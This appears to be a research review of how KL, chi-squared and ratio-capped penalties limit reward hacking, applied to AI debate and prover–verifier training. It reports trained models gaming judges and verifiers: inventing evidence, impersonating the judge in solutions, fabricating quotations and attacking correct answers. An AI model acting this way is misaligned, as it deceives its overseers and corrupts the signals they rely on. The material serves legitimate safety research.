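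Extreme rewards are easier to find if each small step towards them increases the score. To demonstrate this, Kwa and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on a reward with an artificial error, which depended on how many times an answer contained the word "the". A controller adjusted the penalty to aim for a divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it wrote almost nothing but "the", and its reward passed a billion. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

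Zhang, Li and colleagues changed only the tail of an existing reward. They raised the absolute value of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign, so the order of the answers stayed the same. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a KL penalty at β = 1 and used a stronger reward model to check its answers. With the transformed scores, the training reward kept rising as the KL divergence grew, while the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed.

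This is good evidence that a judge can do more damage when its scores have a heavier tail, even if it ranks answers in the same order. But raising scores to the eighth power also turns a 3 into 6,561 while β stays at 1, which makes the penalty much weaker relative to high scores. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the heavier tail and the weaker penalty.

In a second experiment, the heavy tail came from the reward model's weaknesses. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy sent raw token numbers to a reward model, which scored the answer without seeing the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the policy learned to produce answers with abnormally high scores, and the reward distribution developed a heavier upper tail. Scores from a second reward model rose at first but later fell. This setup makes exploitation unusually easy, but it shows that light tails before training don't guarantee light tails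 once training starts to find the judge's weaknesses.

### What a bounded verdict changes

A win probability or a share of votes lies between 0 and 1, so it can't be heavy-tailed, and even an extraordinary lie can't get more reward than one win. Kwa and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to a debater whose reward is such a number. With a fixed β, the odds bound applies instead.

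This removes only the most extreme failure. In *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), the researchers used a reward between 0 and 1 to choose the best of up to 1,024 answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions. With many combinations of models, accuracy rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising. Hsu and colleagues use "heavy tail" differently, to mean that many answers score close to the maximum of a bounded reward, and they found that this varied widely from prompt to prompt. A heavy tail in their sense doesn't allow unlimited reward at vanishing divergence.

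The limit also has to apply to each score separately. If developers leave individual scores unbounded and pass only their average through a function with a maximum, extremely rare answers can still bring the result close to that maximum. Kwa and colleagues point out that a policy can then gain more by reducing its divergence than by earning more reward, which favours the policies in their theorem.

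### Log-odds as a reward

Developers can lose the protection of a bounded verdict by converting it from a probability to log-odds. A judge model usually gives its verdict as a single word, and *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes how to turn this into a probability, p, by dividing the total probability of all tokens that mean "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no" together. p cannot exceed 1, but the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), have no upper limit.

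Suppose the judge gives an honest answer a 99% chance of being right and a lie 99.9999%. If the reward is the probability, then at β = 1 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the lie relative to the honest answer by only 1.01. If the reward is the log-odds, it multiplies them by about 10,000. Using ln p keeps the reward from going above zero, but it can still be arbitrarily negative for an honest answer if the judge is almost certain the answer is wrong, so the odds bound still fails.

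Log-odds are heavy-tailed only if near-certain verdicts are common enough. They exceed t when p is within about e^(−t) of 1. In Hsu and colleagues' model, the share of answers within u of the maximum score is u^(1/κ), where κ is larger when more answers score near the top. If a judge's probabilities followed this model, its log-odds would have the exponential tail e^(−t/κ), which is light. But Z would still be infinite when β ≤ κ, so a penalty that works well for probabilities could fail completely for log-odds.

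There is little direct evidence about judges. Zhou's toxicity classifier had light-tailed log-odds, but it wasn't judging arguments, and the completions didn't come from a model trained to fool it. Zhou also scored the same texts by how improbable their tokens were under a small Qwen model, and none of the standard tail shapes fitted those scores.

Confident mistakes are common. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) calls a verdict "confidently incorrect" when the judge gives a wrong label a probability close to 1. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared 13 models. GPT-4o was right 49.7% of the time, with an average gap of 47 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Its average log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct verdict, was 7.6. If its correct verdicts contributed nothing to that average, its wrong ones averaged about 15, which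 corresponds to a probability of about one in four million for the truth. Such averages depend heavily on how researchers treat verdicts held with complete certainty, and they don't show the shape of the tail. But they suggest that log-odds would be a risky reward for a debater.

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests that a reward model's errors might stay smaller than true value if the model is as capable as the policy and keeps learning from new data. A verifier that trains alongside its prover comes closer to meeting these conditions than a frozen judge does, although verifiers are usually weaker than the provers they check.

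### Bounded rewards and unbounded harm

A judge's verdict can be bounded even when the harm from a wrong verdict is not. A debater loses one debate whether it lies about a date or about a reactor's safety. Kwa and colleagues similarly note that if developers clipped a stock-trading agent's reward, the agent would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. If the true value v includes this harm, x = r − v can be heavy-tailed even though r never exceeds 1.

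A KL budget then gives little protection. If harm follows the Pareto distribution from the earlier example, a policy within 0.0105 nats of the reference model can raise the chance that harm exceeds 10,000 from one in 100 million to one in 1,000.

A fixed β does better, because the limit of e^(1/β) applies no matter how harmful an answer is. At β = 0.2, the chance of harm above 10,000 stays below about 1.5 in a million, and average harm is at most 148 times the reference model's.

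Training only approximates the optimal policy, and when harm is heavy-tailed, a policy that falls slightly short of the optimum can cause a lot of harm. At β = 0.2, a policy whose penalized reward is 0.0021 below the maximum can be 0.0105 nats from the optimum, which is enough for it to cause harm above 10,000 about once in 600 answers. A bounded reward gives training no extra incentive to choose the most harmful lies over equally convincing ones, but if training did choose them, neither the reward nor the divergence would show it.

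## Whether a different constraint does better

A KL budget of 0.1 nats lets a policy make a one-in-a-million lie about 12,000 times more likely. Some researchers conclude that developers are right to anchor the policy to a reference model but use the wrong measure of distance. They propose limiting the ratio of the policy's probability of giving an answer to the reference model's, so that a very rare answer can't become common within a small KL budget.

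### Quantilizers

The simplest proposal, from Jessica Taylor, is to cap the ratio. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, describes a "quantilizer", an agent that picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions, ranked by expected score. With a language model as the trusted distribution and q = 0.1, one could sample 100 answers, have the judge rank them, and return one of the best ten at random.

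This makes no answer more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference model. In the example, an answer y appears among the 100 samples 100 · π_ref(y) times on average, and each sample has at most a one-in-ten chance of selection, so π(y) is at most 10 · π_ref(y). Now let h(y) be the harm that answer y does, which is never negative. Then

Σ π(y) · h(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π_ref(y) · h(y)

The quantilizer's average harm is at most ten times the reference model's, even if the harm has no upper limit and nobody foresaw it. If each lie counts as one unit of harm and the reference model lies once in 10,000 answers, the quantilizer lies at most once in 1,000, whatever the judge believes.

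Taylor also showed that no other policy with the same guarantee scores higher than a quantilizer. If a policy made some answer more than 1/q times as likely as the reference model does, a harm that only this answer causes would break the guarantee. The guarantee therefore caps the ratio of the two probabilities for every answer. The best policy under this cap raises the top-scoring answers to the cap until no probability is left, as a quantilizer does.

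If scores lie between 0 and 1 and training reaches the optimum, a KL penalty with a fixed β already limits how much more likely any answer can become than under the reference model, with a cap of e^(1/β). At β = 0.434 that cap is also ten. The quantilizer's cap needs neither condition, and because the quantilizer uses only the judge's ranking, it behaves the same whether the judge reports probabilities or log-odds. It also raises the average score more under the same cap. If a tenth of the reference model's answers score 1 and the rest score 0, the quantilizer always gives an answer that scores 1, while the KL-penalized policy does so 53% of the time.

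MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a debater quantilizes each turn separately, and each move can be at most ten times more likely than under the reference model, a six-turn deception could become a million times more likely. Applying the cap to the whole debate avoids this but leaves much less room for improvement at each turn.

The method also depends on the trusted distribution. The forum post *When to use quantilization* defends this reliance by arguing that people may forget to include some failures in a reward, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. For debate, the equivalent assumption is that the reference model rarely tells the lies the judge misses. This is doubtful for popular misconceptions, which a human judge may share with the model.

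### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a different constraint from a definition of reward hacking. Developers train on a proxy, such as a judge's score, in place of the true reward. A proxy is r-correlated if, over the states and actions the reference policy encounters, its correlation with the true reward is r > 0. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

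In their traffic simulator, for example, a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as the autonomous cars drive like people. A policy trained only to maximize average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast but left cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

Let T be the policy's gain in true reward over the reference policy and P its gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

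T ≥ (1/r) · (P − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the reference policy's average of (π/π_ref − 1)². Here π and π_ref are the frequencies with which each policy visits a state and takes an action there. The bound follows in four steps:

1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error e, which also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward.
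2. The trained policy's average error equals the reference policy's average of (π/π_ref − 1) · e.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √χ², because e has variance 1.
4. So P is at most r · T + √((1 − r²) · χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

Limiting chi-squared divergence therefore limits the damage from an error when only its variance is known. KL divergence gives a similar limit only if the error has light tails. The policy in the earlier Pareto example has a KL divergence of only 0.0105 nats from the reference model, but a chi-squared divergence of about 100. The theorem requires finite variance, so it doesn't cover errors whose tails are heavy enough to make the variance infinite.

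Laidlaw and colleagues measure divergence over visited states because small changes in behavior can add up. In their simulation of a patient with diabetes, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose levels went far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that writes one answer, measuring divergence over states is equivalent to measuring it over actions. In a debate, a limit on total KL divergence over the transcript also limits how far the later states can shift.

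The theorem guarantees little about rare lies. Suppose the reference model lies once in 10,000 answers, and the judge scores honest answers 0.5 on average and lies 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across all scores. The correlation between score and honesty is then only 0.01, because lies are so rare that nearly all the variation in scores has other causes. With that correlation, the bound is positive only if the policy's gain in score is within 0.005% of the largest gain its chi-squared divergence allows.

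### Results in five environments

Besides traffic and glucose control, Laidlaw and colleagues tested a pandemic simulator whose proxy reward ignores the political damage lockdowns cause, a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes, and a language model. For the language model, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at each method's best penalty strength (higher is better).

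| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visited states and actions | Chi-squared on visited states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
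| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In the glucose simulator, almost all of the further gain came from measuring visited states, and replacing KL with chi-squared added little. Chi-squared made a large difference only in the tomato grid. For the language model, chi-squared's advantage of 0.13 was smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, 0.27, so the experiment is weak evidence for changing the penalty on a chatbot.

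The comparison also uses information that developers wouldn't have. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that developers can't choose the penalty strength that gives the best true reward when they don't know the true reward.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduces χPO, a method for training on pairs of answers that changes one line of DPO. In DPO, the score that a policy implies for an answer is β · ln(π/π_ref), up to a constant. χPO replaces the logarithm with π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref), which amounts to training with a chi-squared penalty and a KL penalty together.

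The extra term matters most for large ratios. Raising an answer from 10 to 1,000 times its reference probability takes a score increase of 4.6β under DPO and about 995β under χPO. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no ratio under χPO's optimal policy can exceed 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.1, the limit is 11, compared with 22,026 for KL alone.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that χPO does nearly as well as any comparison policy that the data cover adequately. With n labeled pairs, the shortfall is at most proportional to √(C/n), where C is one plus the comparison policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference model (without the factor of one-half in their definition). If a policy always gives an answer that the reference model gives 1% of the time, C is 100, so matching that policy to a given accuracy could take about 100 times as many pairs as matching the reference model itself.

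This guarantee assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy, that the scores the policies imply are bounded, and that the answers in each pair come from the reference model. It also assumes that the difference in *true* reward between two answers determines the odds that labelers prefer one to the other. This last assumption matters most for honesty, because under it the learned scores are wrong only through lack of data. If labelers consistently prefer a convincing lie, as Cundy and Gleave's cheap labeler did, the "true reward" in the theorem includes that preference, and more data teaches the model to lie more reliably.

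The guarantee is weaker for games. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that when preferences can be circular, data covering an equilibrium policy aren't enough to find an approximate equilibrium, however many preference pairs there are. The data must also cover good replies to the policy that training produces. A debate dataset would therefore need strong attacks on the debaters' arguments as well as examples of good debating.

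They tested χPO on summarizing online posts with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO and DPO did not differ significantly at DPO's usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass. χPO held up far better when the penalty was weak or training went on too long. Some of this robustness comes from χPO being stricter at the same β, and its policies stayed closer to the reference model in KL divergence. A developer who tunes DPO well may gain little from χPO, but one who can't tell when quality is falling has good reason to prefer it.

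### One lie under four limits

Let q be the probability that the reference model lies and p the probability that the policy does. A chi-squared limit of D requires (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) to be at most D. The table compares the highest p allowed by this limit, a KL budget, a tenfold cap on the ratio, and a limit on total variation distance. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event.

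| Reference model's lies | Total variation 0.1 | KL 0.1 nats | Chi-squared 0.1 | Tenfold cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 60% | 72% | 66% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% | 8.1% | 4.1% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 2.3% | 0.33% | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 1.2% | 0.03% | 0.001% |

These limits differ in strictness. A tenfold cap places no restriction on a lie that the reference model tells half the time, yet it is the tightest of the four for very rare lies. A fairer comparison sets each limit just wide enough for the policy to drop the worse half of the reference model's answers. That takes a total variation of 0.5, a KL divergence of 0.69 nats, a chi-squared divergence of 1 or a twofold cap. A one-in-a-million lie could then reach 50% under the total variation limit, 6.8% under KL, 0.1% under chi-squared and 0.0002% under the cap, so the order for rare lies stays the same.

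Total variation does worst because it measures how much probability moves but not where it goes. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximize expected reward become more probable, even if the reference model is a perfect copy of a trusted person. If those actions are dangerous, the policy can still take them with a fixed probability, even if the trusted person never would. A KL limit rules out any action that has zero probability under the reference model, so Cohen and colleagues keep KL and use the pessimistic imitator as the reference model.

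### What stricter limits give up

A limit on probability ratios restricts rare correct answers as much as rare lies. If the reference model finds the correct answer once in 1,000 tries, a tenfold cap holds the policy to at most one in 100. Suppose the correct answer scores 1 and every other answer 0. At β = 0.1, a KL penalty lets the policy give the correct answer 96% of the time, while the chi-squared penalty in χPO holds it to about 1.1%. That is a heavy loss on the hard questions debate is meant for. Loosening the chi-squared penalty enough to reach 96% would make equally rare lies just as likely wherever the judge preferred them.

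The limits also become harder to use as texts get longer. A policy whose KL divergence from the reference model averages 0.02 nats per token over 500 tokens typically makes its answers about 22,000 times as likely as the reference would, even if it has only changed its style. A tenfold cap on whole texts would forbid such a policy. Chi-squared divergence grows even faster because it compounds across tokens. For small changes it is about twice the KL divergence, or 0.04 per token. Over 500 similar and independent tokens, it reaches 1.04^500 − 1, or about 330 million. An estimate from samples would then depend almost entirely on a few extreme texts.

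Estimation was also a problem in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulators. They trained a second network, a discriminator, to estimate how much more often the policy visits each state than the reference policy does. Liu and colleagues found that the resulting policies still visited some states that the reference policy never visits, even though the penalty for doing so should in theory be unbounded. The discriminator had received too few updates, and training it more made these visits much rarer. Their bound on its error shrinks only as the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound can take 16 times as many samples. In two environments the discriminator detected no such visits, but they caution that it may have missed rare ones.

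Liu and colleagues also replaced the single proxy with the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with it. This improved worst-case reward in their experiments, but developers still have to choose what correlation to assume.

All these limits depend on the reference model. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising β to 0.3 in one experiment lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the KL penalty pulled the policy back towards the reference model's mixture of genuine solutions and exploits that the grader accepts. The penalty helps only if that mixture is better than the one training would otherwise reach. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) draws a similar conclusion about Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties, which need a good enough reference policy or proxy to come close to the best true reward.

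A better algorithm can't remove this dependence. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound for any method that draws answers from a reference model and selects among them with an imperfect judge. In the worst case, the method's true reward falls short of a comparison policy's by at least a quarter of √C times the judge's root-mean-square error, where C measures coverage as before. With C = 100 and an error of 0.1, the shortfall is at least 0.25.

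### Tests on language models

Huang, Block and colleagues also built a sampling method that applies a chi-squared penalty without any training. It accepts or rejects answers from the reference model according to their scores, and past a certain point extra samples no longer change its behavior. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy under best-of-N sampling rose and then fell as N grew, while their method kept its gains, which is useful when the right N is unknown. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) instead proposes looking for the point at which stronger selection starts to reduce true reward, and stopping there.

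Limiting likelihood in only one direction can create a new exploit. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) gives a bonus to answers whose likelihood under the reference model falls between two bounds. Without the lower bound, the model satisfied 43% of the constraints in its instructions, up from 22%, but its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 2.16 and its answers shrank to less than a quarter of their former length. Without the upper bound, it wrote longer and more predictable text, and quality fell to 3.51. Only the version with both bounds improved both measures. A debater could similarly write very predictable text to earn credit for staying close to the reference model while saying little.

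*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of answers that look unusual to the judge, without changing the sampling distribution, and tests this on mathematics and reasoning problems. In Liu and colleagues' language-model task, an 8-billion-parameter model supplied the "true" reward and a 70-million-parameter model supplied the proxy. None of these experiments measured honesty, and a larger reward model, like a smaller one, can give a convincing lie a higher score than an honest answer.

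Repeating Cundy and Gleave's experiment with a chi-squared penalty might show little difference, because the 8-billion-parameter reference model in the follow-up study already lied often. For lies that common, a chi-squared limit is barely tighter than a KL budget of the same size. A more informative test would pair a judge that rewards certain lies with a reference model that tells them perhaps once in 10,000 answers.

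## Debaters and provers trained by reinforcement learning

We can't tell from theory whether the penalty or the game keeps a debater honest, because that depends on which lies the debater learns in training and which ones its opponent learns to expose. Researchers have trained debaters and provers in several experiments since 2024, but none of these experiments was designed to test the KL penalty. Their evidence about it comes from comparisons the researchers made for other reasons.

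### Persuasion without an opponent

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models that faced no opponent. In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In another, a model of similar size wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because people who check programs tend to try only a few easy cases. People then had three minutes to judge each argument and ten to judge each program.

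Training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the answers were right. It also made wrong answers more convincing. For the passages, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. When the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy improved and false approvals rose much less.

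Wen and colleagues don't report a KL coefficient, and it isn't clear that a penalty would have helped. Their model already invented evidence before reinforcement learning. That evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and training made it more persuasive. A KL penalty towards the original model would therefore have had little effect on how often the policy invented evidence.

The results on passages are also in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of the effect to major bugs. Their longer post, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, explains that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, from an average of about 5,000, and that the reward model never saw the passage. The policy usually couldn't work out the answer, so it earned the most reward by guessing and making up support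 for the guess. The supervised model that training started from chose answer B 88.5% of the time, so a KL penalty keeping the policy close to that model would have preserved the guessing.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer policy and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose with the reward. When they cut the passages again in the new setup, accuracy was much lower but didn't fall during training, so the missing text explains only part of the original result. They reran one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues reply that real judges also lack the time to check long documents, and that cutting long texts is common practice. The programming result seems more reliable, although the code also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

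### One penalty, several rewards

Kirchner and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the rules, because they changed the reward while using the same small KL coefficient for every method. They took the coefficient from the default settings for ChatGPT and did not publish its value.

| What the reward depended on | What the prover learned |
|---|---|
| Correct answer only | High accuracy, but solutions that people struggled to check |
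| Verifier's score only | To fool the verifier, with accuracy falling below 20% |
| Verifier's score and a correct answer (helpful role) | Better accuracy, with solutions that people could still check |
| Verifier's score and a wrong answer (sneaky role) | Convincing solutions with subtle errors |

A prover rewarded only for the verifier's score is much like a debater facing a fallible judge. The small penalty did not stop it from exploiting the verifier. Retraining the verifier on the solutions that had fooled it made exploits harder to find. Over successive rounds, the prover generally needed more training to find one, and against some larger verifiers it no longer found any within 8,000 steps.

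This is good evidence that a better judge can prevent a collapse that a small penalty can't. It is weaker evidence for games in general, because the researchers needed the correct answers to retrain the verifier and to reward the helpful prover. They also didn't try a larger penalty, which might have prevented the collapse by itself.

Arnesen and colleagues made a similar comparison between debaters and consultants, training both with DPO at β = 0.5. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved, but training consultants produced no clear trend. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. The consultants seem to have quoted less, and they mostly repeated the same quotations in their second speech. When GPT-4o served as a new judge, its verdicts had a correlation of 0.98 with the original judge's for debaters but only 0.51 for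 consultants, apparently because the consultants had learned what worked on the original judge in particular.

A β of 0.5 sounds strong, but Arnesen and colleagues multiplied the judge's confidence, r, by a constant γ before training. Leaving aside a small supervised term in the loss, their method aims for

β · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = γ · r(y) + constant

This is the optimal policy for a reward of r and a penalty strength of β/γ. With γ = 7 for debaters and 10 for consultants, the effective strengths were 0.071 and 0.05. Since r lies between 0 and 1, under the odds bound, training could make a lie up to 1.2 million times more likely relative to an honest answer for debaters, and up to 485 million times for consultants. Neither penalty was strong enough to guarantee honesty. The consultants' penalty was also weaker, so the two groups differed in penalty strength as well as in whether they had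 an opponent.

The opponent's rebuttals also seem to have added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates, and 75% of the time after reading speeches from two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. Most of the benefit came from reading both sides. The judge's accuracy doesn't measure the debaters' honesty, because half of them had to defend a wrong answer.

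### Debate with a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues ran the largest test so far. Their policy was a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the held-out competition problems by itself. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure results.

The researchers tracked how informative the judge's verdicts were as well as how often the solutions were right. If 75% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything is right 75% of the time but provides no information. They therefore scored the verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are unrelated to it.

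Without a critic, this correlation fell steadily. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising. Alice, the solver, learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or her opponent. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

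With Bob as critic, the correlation stayed stable much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held steady. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points of accuracy, because developers who lack the correct answers can't tell when to stop training. Their statistics somewhat overstate the certainty of the higher peak, since they treat several attempts at the same question as independent.

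Kenton and colleagues call their training algorithm proprietary and don't say whether it includes a KL penalty. They also don't report how far the policies moved from the starting model. They cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so after the same number of steps Alice had probably moved less in debate than in the version without a critic. Some of the delay in exploiting the judge could therefore come from slower movement, which a KL penalty also produces, rather than from Bob's criticism.

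A comparison between two kinds of debate is less open to this objection. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its output to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts then deteriorated fastest with no critic, more slowly with one, and most slowly when Alice could also answer Bob's critique. Adding Alice's answer changed the rules with no reported change in the learning rate, which supports the view that the game itself helped slow the deterioration.

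A penalty might well have prevented the impersonation. Suppose the starting model impersonates the judge in one solution out of 10,000. A policy that always does so has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from it. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.92, nearly as much as the reward for a unanimous verdict. At β = 0.01 it is only 0.09, and impersonating the judge becomes worthwhile if it wins one extra vote in eight. Alice also learned to rely on mathematical shortcuts and kept doing so in the debates. A penalty would discourage this much less if the starting model already skips steps often.

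In another experiment, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Her accuracy started much lower than with the normal instructions, but training raised it to a similar peak, both with and without Bob. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than misleading as instructed. A strong penalty for diverging from the starting model under the same instruction would have slowed or prevented this recovery. Kenton and colleagues consider the test mild because a prompt is easier to override than dishonesty learned in training.

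### Critics that attack correct answers

Bob became less honest as training went on. By default, he was instructed to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and he ended up behaving just like a critic instructed to argue against every solution. He pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems. With the weakened judge, he invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question.

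Kenton and colleagues had to limit Bob's critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing long critiques, and they report in a post about the work that Alice's accuracy collapsed. They accept that Bob may lie, because they would deploy only Alice's first answer and use Bob only for training. In their view, his lies matter only if they make that answer worse.

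A concurrent study discussed by Kenton and colleagues found a similar split between the roles. The study used Qwen models with 30 billion parameters, trained on easier mathematics problems, and does not report using a KL penalty. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to call correct ones wrong, and a weak judge increasingly believed it. In a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree with a solution at first and then attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. These results come from single runs, so they show that this behavior can occur but give little evidence of how often it does.

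Solutions can improve even when the judge rejects most of them, because training depends on the difference between the scores of good and bad solutions. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of correct solutions and 30% of incorrect ones, and spurious attacks lower these rates to 20% and 5%. Correct solutions still score higher on average, so training still favours them.

With a KL penalty, however, the size of the difference matters. At β = 0.1, a difference of 0.5 multiplies the odds of a correct solution by 148, while a difference of 0.15 multiplies them by only 4.5. A dishonest critic can therefore stop an anchored solver from learning much, even if the judge still prefers correct solutions.

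### A prover that barely moved

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested prover–estimator debate, a protocol with a proof that equilibrium play usually gives the right answer. The prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks one to split further, ideally the one where the estimator is most mistaken, and this repeats until a stronger model checks the last claim. Guan and Hou trained the estimator by supervised learning to give accurate probabilities. They trained the prover with GRPO and a KL penalty towards its base model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but don't state the penalty's coefficient, β.

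Guan and Hou conclude that the agents converged to degenerate strategies, including ones that exploit the estimator. But their measurements suggest that the prover hardly learned anything. Its KL divergence stayed almost flat and its average reward mostly negative, while the estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%. The prover was updated only once every five iterations, or about 20 times in a run of 100 iterations. They say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same.

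The experiment therefore doesn't show that a prover becomes deceptive despite a KL penalty. It also can't show whether the penalty kept the prover close to the reference model, because noisy rewards or too few updates would leave the divergence just as flat, and Guan and Hou did not vary β.

Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale. But a model with 1 billion parameters may be too weak for the task whatever its incentives. Runs with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters were similarly noisy, and the largest took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave each smaller claim a probability near 50%, even though it could read the passage. Guan and Hou also kept the debates short, which rules out the long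 chains of argument the protocol is meant to handle.

### What these runs say about the penalty

| Study | KL penalty | Reference model | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Yes | Prover before reinforcement learning | "Small", no value given |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Yes, through DPO | Apparently the supervised model | 0.5, or 0.05 to 0.07 relative to the judge's confidence |
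| Kenton and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Concurrent Qwen study | None reported | None | None |
| Guan and Hou | Yes | Base model | Not stated |

None of these studies varied the KL coefficient β while measuring honesty. Cundy and Gleave did, but with a single model, a lie detector and no opponent. So nobody has yet shown that a KL penalty keeps a trained debater honest, or that a strong penalty fails to.

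The runs show that changing the rules can change the outcome when the penalty stays about the same. With the same small penalty, Kirchner and colleagues' prover produced either sound solutions or convincing but wrong ones, depending on its reward. This favours the view that honesty must come from the game, but the penalties in these runs were all weak or of unknown strength.

Bob's word limit constrains his policy and does some of what a KL penalty would do, by keeping him away from a style of writing that overwhelms the judge. It is a crude substitute because it also rules out long critiques that explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a policy trained strongly against any fixed source of reward will eventually exploit it unless developers add something to prevent this. They present debate as that addition, but in their runs debate worked only with the word limit.

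### Whether each role needs its own penalty

If developers will use only Alice's first answer, she is the one who needs an honest reference model and a β high enough to keep her close to it. Bob's penalty should instead discourage empty rhetoric and invented quotations without preventing him from learning to find real errors.

Freezing a critic amounts to training it with an infinitely strong KL penalty. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that debates with frozen critics did no better than training without a critic, so they consider it essential to train the critic, Bob, alongside Alice. By contrast, selecting stronger critiques made no clear difference in Gould and colleagues' best-of-N study. The two studies used different models and optimized the critic differently, and neither tried a critic with a moderate penalty.

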